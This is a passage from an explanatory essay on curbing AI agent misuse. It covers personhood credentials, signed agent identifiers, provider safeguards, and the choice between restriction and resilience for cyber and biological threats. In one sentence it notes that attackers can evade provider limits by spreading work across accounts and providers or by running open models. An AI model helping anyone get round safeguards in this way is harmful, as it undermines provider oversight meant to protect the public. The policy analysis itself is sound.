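Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed such an authority in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't yet have a credential, then gives them one. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. The site sees the same pseudonym each time the holder returns, so it can allow one account per person, but two sites can't compare pseudonyms to track someone.

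Everyone has to enrol for a credential, which is hardest for people without documents. People can also sell or lend their credentials, or let an agent use them. A campaign that needs ten thousand personas must then find ten thousand willing people, so the credential brings back some of the old need for helpers. It does not stop 1,588 real residents from each using a chatbot to write an objection. The issuer would also gain the power to shut people out of much of the internet. That is a reason to have several issuers, but a person could then collect a credential from each.

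The largest attempt is by World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, which scans people's irises to make sure nobody enrols twice. It began enrolling Americans in 2025, after authorities in Spain and Kenya had already ordered it to stop collecting scans there.

### Labels for agents and limits on customers

An agent identifier marks the machine instead. The agent signs each request with a cryptographic key, so a website can tell which company's agent it is dealing with and, in some proposals, who is responsible for it. The site can then limit, charge or refuse the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, and Visa announced a similar scheme for shopping agents in October of that year.

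Labelling mostly burdens honest operators, since a dishonest one can leave the label off and imitate a person with a browser. Labels help honest operators get better treatment, but they keep out dishonest agents only if sites distrust all unlabelled traffic. Ordinary visitors would then have to prove that they are human, which again requires someone to issue credentials.

Model providers can also impose limits by refusing some requests, watching for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act contains little about deliberate misuse, while its accompanying voluntary code of practice sets out extensive precautions for providers. Providers' limits also get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic therefore lets security professionals apply for access without some of its safeguards, which means they have to prove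 their good faith to a private company. Attackers can spread their work over several accounts and providers to avoid the limits, or run an open model themselves.

### Resilience or restriction

Restriction is meant to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers, and resilience to reduce the harm attackers can do once they have them. Whether the balance favours attack or defence matters for choosing between the two, though *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that the question is useful, since the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way. Spreading a technology widely makes sense if defenders gain once both sides have enough of it, but makes things worse if attackers gain at every level, as with the missiles.

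*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for restriction because an engineered disease could spread long before anyone had developed and distributed a cure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that even a better model may find no cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model designed. Where one successful attack could kill a great many people, even a short delay is valuable. The argument is weaker for software, where a developer can repair a flaw for everyone who installs the update.

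Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience because it works whichever model the attacker uses and wherever it came from. They recommend paying experts to look for flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids as well as in technology companies, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more effectively. They argue that the damage will be greater if restrictions fail after years without preparation. They admit that resilience needs many public bodies to act together, which the American government has not been good at.

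The time gained by restriction depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's figure of a few months is consistent with Epoch AI's late-2025 estimate, which put the average gap at about three months on a general index of ability, though the gap may be longer for a particular skill such as finding flaws. At the rate recorded between May and November 2026, open-source maintainers would make about 290 repairs in three months, while more than 4,400 reported flaws are waiting. They can repair the worst flaws first, but a three-month delay will protect little else unless somebody pays for more people to do the repairs or maintainers come to trust models to write them.
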